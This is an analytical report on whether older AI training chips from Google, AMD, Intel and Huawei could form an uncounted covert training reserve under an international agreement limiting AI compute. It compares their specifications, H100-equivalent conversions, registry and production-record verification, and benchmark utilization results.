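# Older Non-Nvidia AI Chips as Covert Training Capacity

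## The older chips and the concern about hidden training capacity

Proposals to limit AI training by international agreement mostly rely on counting chips. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and few companies can make them, so a treaty body that knew where they all were could check how their owners used them. The proposals usually measure computing power against the H100, a 2022 chip from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market. But Google, AMD, Intel and Huawei have also produced training chips since 2017, and many of the older ones presumably still work. If states agreed to limit training and track the chips used for it, could these older chips go uncounted, and could a state that hid some of them train a significant model?

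Existing plans do not clearly cover older chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: steering newly made chips into monitored facilities, finding the chips that already exist, and preventing forbidden uses of monitored chips. They think finding existing chips is the task most likely to fail as the amount of computing that matters shrinks. Their confidence in monitoring also depends on covering only AI accelerators and excluding "legacy and general-purpose chips that lack built-in security". A training chip from 2019 is both an AI accelerator and a legacy chip without built-in security.

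### How chips train a model

An accelerator is a chip built to do the matrix arithmetic of neural networks much faster than a general-purpose processor. A neural network is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values. At each step the chips run a batch of examples through the network, compare its output with the right answer, work backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust the parameters to reduce it. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Each of the two cores in Google's TPU v2, for example, has a 128-by-128 grid of multipliers and adders that performs 32,768 operations per clock cycle (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*).

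One such operation, an addition or a multiplication, is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of how big a training run was. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip is; a TFLOP/s is a trillion per second. No training run gets the full rated speed. Chips wait for data to arrive from memory, wait for one another, and sometimes fail. Utilization is the share of the rated speed that ends up as useful model arithmetic, and it ties the other quantities together:

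training compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilization × time

Nobody trains a large model on one chip because it would take too long. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues calculate that a single H100 would need 11,691 days, or 32 years, to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most their draft would allow in one training run. A thousand H100s would need less than twelve days. Both figures assume the chips run at their full rated speed; at 40 percent utilization, the thousand chips would take about 29 days.

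Memory is the other reason. During training, the chips have to store each parameter along with its pending correction and some running averages, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter under the most common method. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes before it processes any text. To keep training fast, this data is normally held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is packaged with the chip. Many older chips have 32 gigabytes of HBM, so the model needs at least 35 of them just to fit.

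Chips that train a model together must also exchange results at every step, so slow links leave fast chips idle. Google wires its TPUs into pods of 256 chips for TPU v2, 1,024 for v3 and 4,096 for v4. A hidden stock of chips would not necessarily have to sit in one place. Google trained early versions of its Gemini model on pods in several data centers, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, though it had its own very fast network to connect them.

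Researchers compare chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed in dense 16-bit arithmetic (without shortcuts that skip zeros) by the H100's 989.5 TFLOP/s. Huawei's first Ascend 910, rated at 320 TFLOP/s, is 0.32 H100-equivalents. The conversion is crude because it ignores memory, software and the links between chips. Scher and colleagues accept that memory matters in training but think it matters less than speed. The conversion may be fair for a treaty definition, but it probably overstates what an old chip can do, since a chip with a respectable rated speed may have little memory and neglected software.

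### The four families

Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) for its own data centers, and the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC manufactured the early generations. Jouppi and colleagues date TPU v2, Google's first training chip, to 2017, v3 to 2018 and v4 to 2021. Google opened TPUs to cloud customers in 2018, but only to rent (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and used them mostly for its own work, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google's parent Alphabet, told investors in July 2026 that TPUs had reached customers' data centers "for the first time in Q2", according to Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026). TPU v2 to v4 therefore seem to have spent their most useful years in Google's own data centers, and there are no sales records to trace them by.

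AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in graphics chips, launched the MI100 in 2020 and the MI250X in 2021. TSMC made both chips, and AMD sold them on the open market. The best-known buyers were supercomputing centers. The MI250X powers Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and LUMI, in Finland. These machines run scientific simulations as well as AI, so a buyer can have a legitimate reason to own thousands of such chips that is unrelated to language models.

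Gaudi came from Habana Labs, an Israeli startup that unveiled the first version in 2019. Intel bought Habana that December. Jouppi and colleagues list the purchase among four startup acquisitions that Intel made in response to the first TPU. Gaudi 2 followed in 2022. Although Intel runs its own chip factories, TSMC manufactured both generations. Intel sold Gaudi chips in servers, and Amazon's cloud service rented out machines containing the first version.

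Huawei's Ascend 910 is the Chinese chip in the group. HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, designed it, and TSMC began making it in 2019. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, traced its history through technical documents for the chip and for more than 20 server products. Huawei's customers included data centers with ties to the Chinese government, such as AI centers in Changsha and Chongqing and a national computing hub in Guizhou province. TSMC stopped making the chip in 2020, when the US Commerce Department effectively barred foreign manufacturers from producing Huawei's chips.

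The names of Huawei's first- and second-generation Ascend 910 chips are easy to confuse. The first generation came in five models, including the Ascend 910 B and the 910 B Pro. The second generation is the Ascend 910B, without the space, and its models run from 910B1 to 910B4. It first appeared in documentation in October 2022, and Huawei had redesigned it so that SMIC, a manufacturer in mainland China, could make it. A purchase notice that mentions a "910 B" could therefore refer to a chip made in Taiwan before the cutoff or to a later design meant for a Chinese factory, and anyone counting chips from such notices could easily misclassify them.

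### Old, homegrown or hidden

Discussions of these chips tend to conflate four properties: being old, being designed by a company in the country that holds them, being made in that country, and being hidden from outsiders. A chip is hidden only if outsiders don't know that it exists or where it is, and neither its age nor its origin guarantees that.

Frontier's MI250X chips are old, were designed in America and made in Taiwan, and anyone can look up which building they are in. The first Ascend 910 was designed in China, but TSMC made it, so there should be a record of it outside China. The records for chips made by SMIC are in China, where a foreign inspector would find them much harder to get. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Those chips are fairly new and were designed and made outside China, but outsiders may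 have lost track of many of them.

A covert reserve is a stock of working chips that a state could use for training and that the other parties to an agreement do not know of or cannot monitor. To work, TPU v4 chips need a host computer for every four chips, liquid cooling and, for a full pod, 48 optical switches to connect the racks. Jouppi and colleagues recall that a TPU v3 system was unusable until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, whereas Google could use each 64-chip rack of v4 as soon as it was ready. The operators also need software that translates a model into the chip's own instructions, and the chip's maker may have moved on to newer designs. A state that retired whole racks and kept the cables would therefore be much closer to having training capacity than one that stored only bare chips.

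Old chips are less of a problem when outsiders know about them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe monitoring devices that inspectors could attach to existing chips that lack trustworthy security features, although engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these devices. Otherwise, inspectors could have the chips' power cut and check that it stays off. Baker and colleagues treat checking for undeclared computing as a separate task, which includes showing that nobody has hidden data centers or large, scattered collections of chips. They are concerned with thousands of chips running for several months, so a covert reserve would have to reach roughly that scale to count as a violation in their terms.

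Either the United States or China could be suspected of hiding training capacity. The United States might turn to Google, whose older TPUs never had to leave the company's custody, or to its own national laboratories. China might use the Ascend 910s in its city computing centers. Scher and colleagues expect each side to want proof that the other has declared everything. Scher and Thiergart assume a cheater with billions of dollars to spend, and the high running costs of old chips would do little to deter one.

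### Why production records matter

Owners would declare their chips to a registry, and inspectors would visit data centers to count them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this arrangement to the START nuclear weapons treaty. Monitors would also track each new chip from the factory to its data center. The number of chips that someone could be hiding would then be the number ever made, minus those declared and those that owners can prove they destroyed.

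For new chips, inspectors at the factory can supply the production figure, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. For older chips, the figure has to come from company records. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). It also made all four of the older families, so its order books could in principle be used to set an upper limit on the total. The number still working would be lower, since some chips fail testing and others wear out. It is harder to prove that a missing chip no longer works, so Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy even broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use elsewhere.

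Whether older chips count depends on the definition. Scher and Thiergart take theirs from US export controls, which depend partly on performance, so it could exclude the slowest older chips. The draft treaty's definition is broader. It explicitly names TPUs and other accelerators, and allows for any hardware that an owner could effectively repurpose for AI.

Its plan for finding existing chips is narrower. Scher and colleagues would collect sales records "covering the previous few years" from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, along with AI chip startups and server makers. For an agreement signed in 2027, a four-year search would start in 2023, after Huawei had lost TSMC as its manufacturer and Frontier had received its chips. They do not name Google, whose sales records would hardly help because it kept its older TPUs for itself.

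## What the rated specifications show

Inspectors could learn from a chip registry how many chips a state owns, but not how much training it could do with them. To estimate that, they would probably start with each chip's rated speed.

Makers calculate this speed rather than measuring it. They multiply the number of arithmetic units on the chip by the operations each performs per clock cycle and by the number of cycles per second. The first-generation Ascend 910 has 32 cores, according to TechInsights, a firm that analyzes chips, and each core has 4,096 units that can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle. At a billion cycles per second, that comes to about 262 TFLOP/s (TechInsights gives 256), and the same chip would reach 320 if its clock speed were 22 percent higher. AMD likewise rates the MI250X at its top clock speed.

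The table below compares the older chips with the H100. "Process" is the generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number generally means denser circuits. Bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory. Makers report the speed of the links between chips differently. Jouppi and colleagues give the speed in one direction, while AMD and Intel add both directions together, which doubles the figure. The table gives the speed in one direction, except possibly for the Ascend, where TechInsights does not specify which it means. Most of the other figures come from the makers, including Intel (2025) for Gaudi 2 and Habana Labs' *Gaudi Training Platform White Paper* (2020) for Gaudi 1.

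| Chip | Year | Process | Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links, one way (GB/s) | Largest standard system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 16 nm | 46 | 16 | 0.7 | 248 | Pod of 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 16 nm | 123 | 32 | 0.9 | 280 | Pod of 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 7 nm | 275 | 32 | 1.2 | 300 | Pod of 4,096 |
| AMD MI100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 184.6 | 32 | 1.2 | 138 | Server with two groups of 4 |
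| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 6 nm | 383 | 128 | 3.2 | 400 | Node of 4 (in Frontier) |
| Gaudi 1 | 2019 | 16 nm | No published figure | 32 | 1.0 | 125 | Server of 8; sample designs up to about 2,000 |
| Gaudi 2 | 2022 | 7 nm | 432 | 96 | 2.5 | 300 | Server of 8 |
| Ascend 910 (first generation) | 2019 | 7 nm | 256 to 320 | 32 | 1.2 | 90 | Cluster of up to 4,096 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 4 nm | 989.5 | 80 | Over 3 | 450 | Server of 8 |

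None of the older chips reaches half the H100's speed, but their memory compares better. The MI250X and Gaudi 2 hold more than the H100, and every older chip with a published rating has more memory relative to its speed. To match 1,000 H100s on paper, a state would need about 3,100 of the fastest Ascend 910s, which would have 99 terabytes of memory in total, compared with 80 for the H100s. A stock of old chips would therefore not be short of memory overall, but the memory would be split into small amounts across many chips, which would have to exchange more data to work on one model.

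That makes the links important, and the figures in the table are only partly comparable. Google's links run through an entire pod, so a TPU v4 has its full 300 GB/s for exchanges among 4,096 chips. For the other manufacturers' chips, the figure mostly applies within a single server. Habana Labs' *HLS Gaudi2 Datasheet* (2023) shows that the standard server uses 21 of each Gaudi 2's 24 network ports to connect it to the seven other chips. The remaining three can carry 37.5 GB/s out of the server. Fast links connect Ascend 910s only in groups of four, and Huawei's eight-chip server has one 100-gigabit port per chip, or 12.5 GB/s, for outside traffic.

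On these figures, a large stock of TPU v4s would be much better suited to training one big model than a stock of Ascend 910s with the same total speed, if the TPUs' pods were still intact. Outside the server, Gaudi's links are slower than Google's, but they use ordinary Ethernet, for which many companies make switches.

### Converting to H100-equivalents

A TPU v4 equals 0.28 H100-equivalents when both chips use 16-bit numbers (275 ÷ 989.5 trillion operations per second). The H100's speed doubles to 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The TPU v4 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so its speed stays at 275, or 0.14 H100-equivalents when measured against the H100's 8-bit speed.

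Both conversions are in use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses 8-bit speeds in its *AI Chip Sales* database because it understands that major labs now train with 8-bit numbers. Epoch expects the choice to make little difference in most cases, since halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, but the speed of several of the older chips does not double.

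| Chip | H100-equivalents, 16-bit | H100-equivalents, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| TPU v3 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| TPU v4 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| AMD MI100 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| AMD MI250X | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Gaudi 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Ascend 910, fastest version | 0.32 | 0.32 |

AMD's two chips have an 8-bit mode, but it is no faster than their 16-bit mode, as StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI100 GPU Announced* shows for the MI100. Gaudi 2 and the Ascend 910 are twice as fast in 8-bit mode, as is the H100. The choice of rule therefore affects some countries' totals more than others'. A stock of 100,000 TPU v4s would count as 28,000 H100-equivalents under one rule and 14,000 under the other, whereas 100,000 of the fastest Ascend 910s would count as 32,000 under both.

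The 16-bit rule seems better for judging what old chips could train. The Ascend's 8-bit mode works only with whole numbers, and AMD, in its white paper on the MI100's design, considers that format useful mainly for running finished models. If the conversion counted only 8-bit modes suited to training, the Ascend's figure would also fall by half, to 0.16. Gaudi 2 would keep its 0.44 because it has a floating-point 8-bit mode. The 8-bit rule is still useful for estimating how far old chips would lag behind a rival who trains in 8-bit on H100s.

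US export controls use another measure, total processing performance, which is speed multiplied by the number of bits. A TPU v4 scores 4,400 (275 × 16) and an H100 about 15,800, so the ratio is again 0.28. IFP, a think tank in Washington, puts the H100 at almost ten times the export threshold, which implies a threshold of roughly 1,600. A TPU v3 would exceed that with 1,968, but a TPU v2 would fall well short with 736, and it would take more than 21 TPU v2s to match one H100. The actual rules have other conditions, but a treaty that borrowed this cutoff alone would leave TPU v2s uncounted.

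"16-bit" can refer to either FP16 or bf16. FP16 uses more of its bits for precision, while bf16, which Google introduced with TPU v2, uses more for range. Numbers in training can grow too large for FP16, and programmers sometimes have to adjust their methods to prevent this, as AMD explains in the same white paper. They have few such problems with bf16. The MI100 runs at 92.3 TFLOP/s in bf16, half its FP16 speed, which makes it worth 0.09 H100-equivalents instead of 0.19. AMD removed this penalty in the MI250X, which is therefore 2.1 times as fast as the MI100 in FP16 but 4.2 times as fast in bf16 (AMD, 2022).

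Gaudi 1 is missing from the conversion table because Habana's white paper doesn't give a peak speed. Gwennap (2019), in *Habana Offers Gaudi for AI Training*, found the company "tight-lipped" about the design and could only infer how it worked. Habana projected that the chip would slightly outperform Nvidia's older V100 on one simple image-recognition model, which is a weak basis for conversion. Gaudi 2 also lacked a published speed when it came out in 2022, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel Habana Gaudi2 Purportedly Outperforms Nvidia's A100* pointed out. Intel had long argued that such figures were a poor guide to AI performance, according to *Intel Gaudi's third and final hurrah is an AI accelerator* (2024).

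Intel's argument is reasonable, but a treaty that defined chips by their rated speed would need another way to classify chips that have no rating. It would also have to specify which edition of a document to use, because ratings can change between editions. Intel (2024) rated the later Gaudi 3 at 1,835 TFLOP/s, but a year later the company gave a figure of 1,678, which is 9 percent lower.

### Huawei's ratings and names

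Huawei's figures for the first-generation Ascend 910 vary within a single brochure, the 2020 *Atlas AI Computing Solution*. It lists a plug-in card in versions with 256 and 280 TFLOP/s. A liquid-cooled rack of 64 chips provides up to 20,480 TFLOP/s, or 320 per chip. A cluster of 4,096 chips provides "up to 1 EFLOPS" (a million TFLOP/s), or 244 per chip. Different models, cooling and rounding may explain much of this variation. Multiplying 4,096 chips by the highest per-chip figure would give a total about 30 percent above Huawei's own.

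The second generation's rated gain also depends on how Huawei counts. The best Ascend 910B is rated at 400 TFLOP/s, 80 more than the best first-generation chip. CSET attributes 40 of the 80 to a faster clock and 20 to a design change. Each core does most of its work in a matrix unit, which multiplies tables of numbers, and has a vector unit for simpler operations on lists of numbers. The 910B has two vector units per core instead of one.

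CSET attributes the remaining 20 to a change in how Huawei calculated its ratings. Huawei counted only the matrix units for its first-generation chips but also included the vector units for the 910B. CSET calculates that the old chip would have scored 340 under the newer method, so the real gain was 60.

The exact split is open to question. CSET notes that software apparently could not use the first generation's vector units for machine learning. If so, Huawei had good reason to leave them out of that chip's rating. The split also differs under CSET's formula, in which each 910B core performs 8,704 operations per cycle. A matrix unit like the first generation's would perform 8,192 of those, so the vector units would supply about 24 of the 400 TFLOP/s, not the 40 that CSET's split implies. On either calculation, the newer chip is only modestly faster than the old one.

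The newer chip is faster even though it has fewer working cores, 20 to 25 compared with the older chip's 30 to 32. By CSET's formula, a 25-core chip has to run at about 1.84 GHz to reach 400 TFLOP/s, while the older chip needs about 1.22 GHz to reach 320 TFLOP/s.

CSET has two explanations for the missing cores. SMIC may have made dies with all 32 cores, but with so many defects that Huawei could switch on only 20 to 25 cores per die. Or Huawei may have designed a smaller die so that SMIC could cut more of them from each wafer, the silicon disc on which factories make chips. CSET estimates that 120 of the original dies fit on a wafer, and that removing six cores would raise this to 131. But Huawei also enlarged one of the on-chip memories from 32 to 192 megabytes, which would use up some of the space saved. Both explanations suggest that SMIC could not make enough good chips at the time.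 Anyone who knew how many wafers of the original die TSMC had processed could multiply that number by 120 to get an upper limit on first-generation chips.

The first-generation "910 B" and the second-generation "910B" are easily confused, and their ratings do little to help. Epoch AI notes that people commonly quote the 910B at 320 TFLOP/s, although its versions range from 280 to 400. The fastest first-generation chip is also rated at 320 TFLOP/s.

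The first-generation card rated at 280 TFLOP/s most closely matches the 910B4, which has the same rating and the same 32 GB of memory. They differ in the number of active cores and in memory bandwidth, which is 1,228 GB/s for the older chip and 800 GB/s for the 910B4, but a purchase notice might well omit such details. The other 910B models have 64 GB, so memory size would distinguish them from the older card. The word order of chip names also varies, as with the chip officially named the "910 Pro B", which CSET calls the "910 B Pro".

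### How many chips a large model needs

A memory figure can be turned into a minimum number of chips. Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, studied how to train a model with a trillion parameters on Frontier's MI250X chips. They put the memory it needs at 24 terabytes:

24,000 GB ÷ 32 GB = 750 chips

24,000 GB ÷ 128 GB = 187.5, so 188 chips

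The TPU v3 and v4, the MI100, Gaudi 1 and the first Ascend 910 each have 32 GB of memory. Only the MI250X has 128 GB. With TPU v2s, which have 16 GB each, the model would need 1,500 chips, or almost six full pods.

Dash and colleagues also give a lower figure of 14 terabytes, based on an itemized count of 14 bytes per parameter instead of the usual 16. That would fit on 438 chips with 32 GB each or 110 with 128 GB. But the figure leaves out the intermediate results that chips must keep while processing each batch, and the software's own overhead. When the researchers ran the model for ten training steps, they spread each copy over 256 MI250X chips, well above even the higher minimum.

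Training the model quickly would take many more chips than these. Dash and colleagues estimate that training such a model on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the 750 chips were Ascend 910s, all running continuously at 320 TFLOP/s, the job would take almost 16 years. A state with enough old chips to finish in a few months would have far more memory than the model required.

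Small memories would still slow the work down. Splitting each layer between several chips can make a large model fit, but the chips must then exchange results after every layer. Dash and colleagues advise keeping such splits within one server, because Frontier's links between servers carry only 25 GB/s each way. A Frontier server has 512 GB of memory on its four MI250Xs. A Huawei server has 256 GB on eight Ascend 910s, and its fast links join only groups of four chips, which leaves much less room to split a layer efficiently.

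### What a specification cannot show

A chip's rated speed does not reveal its internal bottlenecks. The first Ascend 910's rating of 320 TFLOP/s depends only on its matrix units. CSET suspects that the chip had a bottleneck because the single vector unit in each core may have been too slow to keep up with the matrix unit. Huawei's decision to add another vector unit fits that explanation.

Specifications also describe new chips, so they don't show the condition of a particular stock years later. Epoch AI considers operations per second the most useful single measure, but calls its own conversion an imperfect proxy.

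Similar ratings can be misleading. CSET concluded that the Ascend 910 fell short of Nvidia's A100 in practice, even though its top rating is slightly higher than the 312 TFLOP/s of the A100, which came out a year later.

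## Training speed measured in benchmarks and scaling tests

Engineers check a chip's rated speed by timing how fast it trains a real model over a few steps or a few hours. They usually discard the model afterwards. These tests cover some of the older chips far better than others. Most of the tests date from 2020 to 2024 and show what expert teams could do with the software of the time, though two studies of AMD's MI250X came out in 2025.

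The best-known benchmark is MLPerf, a set of timed training tasks from the industry consortium MLCommons. Each task ends when the model reaches a quality target. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* gives a target of 75.9 percent accuracy for ResNet-50, an image-recognition model. Chipmakers mostly enter their own machines and tune them beforehand, so an MLPerf time is probably close to the best that a chip could do on that task at that date.

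### How utilization is calculated

The usual method, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) takes from Google's work on its PaLM language model, starts with the number of operations that training needs for each token:

operations per token = 6N + 12 × L × H × Q × T

N is the number of parameters. Each parameter takes part in two operations in the forward pass through the network, one multiplication and one addition, and four in the backward pass, for a total of six. The second term covers attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others. L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads (parallel comparisons) per layer, Q the size of each head, and T the number of tokens in a sequence. Dividing the chips' combined rated speed by the operations per token gives the maximum number of tokens they could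 process per second. Utilization is the share of that maximum they reach.

In June 2023, Intel (2023) announced that 384 Gaudi 2 cards had completed MLPerf's new language-model test in 311 minutes. The test uses GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, but covers only a small part of its training. According to MLCommons slides hosted by Kisaco Research, that part is about 1.3 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the model has 96 layers. Its H × Q is 12,288.

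6 × 175 billion + 12 × 96 × 12,288 × 2,048 ≈ 1.08 trillion operations per token

1.08 trillion × 1.3 billion tokens ≈ 1.40 × 10²¹ operations

1.40 × 10²¹ ÷ (384 cards × 18,660 seconds) ≈ 196 TFLOP/s per card

196 ÷ 432 (the card's rated speed) ≈ 45 percent

This estimate could be off by a few points because the token count is rounded. The test was 1 percent of GPT-3's training according to Intel's announcement, but 0.4 percent according to the slides. The lower figure must be closer to correct, because at 1 percent the cards would have run faster than their rated speed.

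Utilization figures from different teams are not always comparable. To save memory, many teams delete intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. This adds about a third to the chips' work without training the model any further. Only some teams count the repeated work, so the same run could be reported at 40 percent utilization or at 30 percent.

### AMD's MI250X

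Much of the public evidence on the MI250X comes from the Frontier supercomputer. Each MI250X contains two dies, which software treats as separate chips with 64 GB of memory each. Researchers often call each die a "GPU", which has caused confusion about the size of the largest early test, run by Dash and colleagues, a team mostly from Oak Ridge. They report using "3072 MI250X GPUs" but mean dies, so the test used 1,536 MI250Xs. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) lists the same test with 3,072 dies in a table but 1,024 MI250Xs in the text.

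Dash and colleagues reached 38.4 percent of rated speed with a model of 22 billion parameters, 36.1 percent with one of 175 billion and 32.0 percent with one of a trillion.

The trillion-parameter model has 128 layers. The training setup split each layer into eight slices, one for each half-chip in a server, so that the frequent exchanges within a layer stayed on the server's fast links. It also divided the layers into 64 groups of two, one group per server. Each batch of text is split into pieces that pass through the 64 servers in order, so the later servers sit idle until the first piece reaches them. The share of time wasted is roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of pieces in the batch. With 64 groups and 1,600 pieces, that is about 4 percent.

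One copy of the model therefore occupied 512 half-chips. To use more of the machine, Dash and colleagues ran up to six copies side by side on different text and combined their results after each batch. The speed per chip did not fall when they enlarged the batch along with the number of copies, but it fell 13 percent when they held the batch at about 8,000 sequences.

The second result is probably the better guide to a real training run. The first needed a batch of 9,600 sequences, or almost 20 million tokens, and Dash and colleagues knew of no open model trained with a batch of more than 16 million tokens. They warn that very large batches can make training diverge, so a developer can't enlarge the batch indefinitely to make use of more chips.

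These speeds took a lot of tuning. The team used 128 servers to search automatically for good settings for the 175-billion-parameter model, and many trials ran out of memory. The best setting from the search apparently reached 22 TFLOP/s per half-chip, while the team's final recipe reached 69. A faster way of computing attention contributed up to 30 percent. A less expert team with the same chips could easily have reached only a fraction of this speed.

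Training speed also depends on the number and width of a model's layers. Yin, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier*, varied both in models of around a billion parameters. Speeds ranged from 58 to 76 TFLOP/s per half-chip, or 30 to 40 percent of the rating.

#### Scaling up to 16,384 chips

Singh and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, ran much larger tests with their own training software, AxoNN. They used more half-chips as they made the model larger, up to 32,768 for a model with 320 billion parameters. Each test lasted ten steps, and they averaged the last eight.

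| MI250X chips | Half-chips | Model (billions of parameters) | Reported share of rated speed | Estimate without repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 512 | 5 | 41.1% | 31% |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 20 | 37.0% | 28% |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 80 | 36.3% | 27% |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 160 | 32.4% | 24% |
| 16,384 | 32,768 | 320 | 22.0% | 17% |

The last column reduces the reported figures by a quarter because Singh and colleagues seem to have counted recomputation. They project that 8,192 half-chips would need 25.5 days to train the 80-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens. By the simple rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is 53 TFLOP/s per half-chip, or 28 percent of the rating, compared with the 36.3 percent they report for the same model and machine. They had recomputation switched on, which would account for almost all of the difference.

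The 32 percent from Dash and colleagues might need the same correction, which would lower it to 24 percent, because they also used recomputation and report all the operations the chips performed. However, they say this total closely matches what the model requires.

Speed per chip falls slowly up to 4,096 chips and steeply between 8,192 and 16,384. That last doubling raised total speed by only 35 percent, which Singh and colleagues attribute to growing communication overhead. But even the smallest system in the table runs far below its rated speed, partly because of the chip itself. In their test of multiplying large tables of numbers, one half-chip reached at most 65 percent of its rated speed, while Nvidia's A100 reached 90 percent.

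The AxoNN team also found a software fault that could have halved their training speed. One kind of multiplication in the largest model ran at 6 percent of the rated speed, while others reached 55 percent. The team changed AxoNN to time three ways of doing each multiplication and keep the fastest, which cut the computing time per batch from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds. The same change gained only a few percent on most of the smaller models. AMD staff helped with the work, and the team entered it for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award, so these figures come from people with strong reasons to maximize speed.

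Singh and colleagues also ran AxoNN on Nvidia's chips, which allows a fairly direct comparison. On a 40-billion-parameter model, they got 144 TFLOP/s from each MI250X, 151 from each A100 and 268 from each H100. The MI250X was thus slightly slower than the A100, although its rated speed is 23 percent higher. An earlier A100 test that they cite was also faster than Dash and colleagues' MI250X test, reaching 163 TFLOP/s per chip on a trillion-parameter model, compared with 122.

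The MI250X delivered 0.54 H100-equivalents in this test, more than the 0.39 its rated speed implies. The difference is due as much to the H100s, which ran at only 27 percent of their rated speed, as to the MI250X.

#### Working around slow links

*Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (Xu, Shafi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the links between Frontier's servers have half the bandwidth of those between standard Nvidia A100 servers. The Ohio State University team looked for a way to send less data over these links.

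In a common method called ZeRO-3, every chip holds a small slice of the model and must collect the other slices from across the machine before computing a layer. Xu and colleagues instead kept a full set of parameters on each MI250X, split between the chip's two halves, which are connected by the fastest links. They spread the corrections to the parameters over a single server and only the optimizer's running averages over the whole machine. They also rounded many of the numbers to 8 or 4 bits before sending them.

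On 192 MI250Xs, a 20-billion-parameter model trained 1.71 times as fast as with ZeRO++, an earlier improvement on ZeRO-3, and 2.4 times as fast as with ZeRO-3. Despite the rounding, the model seemed to learn about as well over up to 14 billion tokens.

Better software can therefore partly make up for a machine's weak network years after the machine launched. But this method only works for models of up to about 36 billion parameters, because the parameters have to fit on one MI250X. Xu and colleagues report speedups but not utilization, so their result doesn't show whether the method beats the 36 percent utilization that AxoNN reached by other means.

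### Intel's Gaudi

Intel entered Gaudi 2 in the GPT-3 test three times. Byrne noted in *MLPerf Benchmarks GPT Training Times* that the first round included only one other chipmaker's products, Nvidia's. The last two columns below repeat the earlier calculation, assuming each system needed the same 1.3 billion tokens.

| Round | System | Minutes | Number format | TFLOP/s per chip | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
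| June 2023 | 384 Gaudi 2 | 311 | 16-bit | 196 | 45% |
| November 2023 | 384 Gaudi 2 | 153.6 | 8-bit | 396 | 46% |
| June 2024 | 1,024 Gaudi 2 | 66.9 | Probably 8-bit | 341 | 39% |
| June 2023 | 3,584 H100 | 10.9 | 8-bit | 598 | 30% |

In the second round, Intel halved the training time by switching to 8-bit numbers. Utilization hardly changed, because the card's rated speed also doubles in that format. Dividing the new speed by the old 16-bit rating would give 92 percent, which would wrongly suggest that the card was almost fully used.

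For the third round, Intel used 2.7 times as many cards and finished 2.3 times as fast. Some of the shortfall may come from batch size rather than idle time. Larger systems tend to use larger batches, and a model trained with larger batches may need more tokens to reach the target.

The same caution applies to the H100 result, which Nvidia achieved with nine times as many chips as Intel used in its first two entries. Per chip, Gaudi 2 ran at 0.33 of the H100's speed in June 2023 and at 0.66 after the switch to 8-bit numbers, compared with a rating of 0.44. Both ratios overstate Gaudi 2's relative speed because its system was smaller. The MI250X also compares much less well with this H100 result than it did with the H100 in AxoNN. Without repeated work, AxoNN got about 108 TFLOP/s from each MI250X on the 40-billion-parameter model. That is 0.18 of what Nvidia's engineers got from an H100 in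 8-bit arithmetic, close to the 0.19 implied by the rated 8-bit speeds. An old chip's value in H100-equivalents can thus vary by a factor of three, depending on how skillfully the H100 is programmed and which number format it uses.

Intel ran all of these Gaudi tests itself and said that customers could expect similar results, because its first entry used DeepSpeed, a widely used open-source library, and no custom software. Results from outside tests are more mixed. *Introducing Milabench* (2024) compared Gaudi 2 with the A100, the H100 and AMD's newer MI300X. Gaudi 2 did well in a synthetic test of raw arithmetic, but that advantage did not fully carry over to training real models such as BERT, an early language model. In 16-bit arithmetic, it trailed the H100 in both kinds of test.

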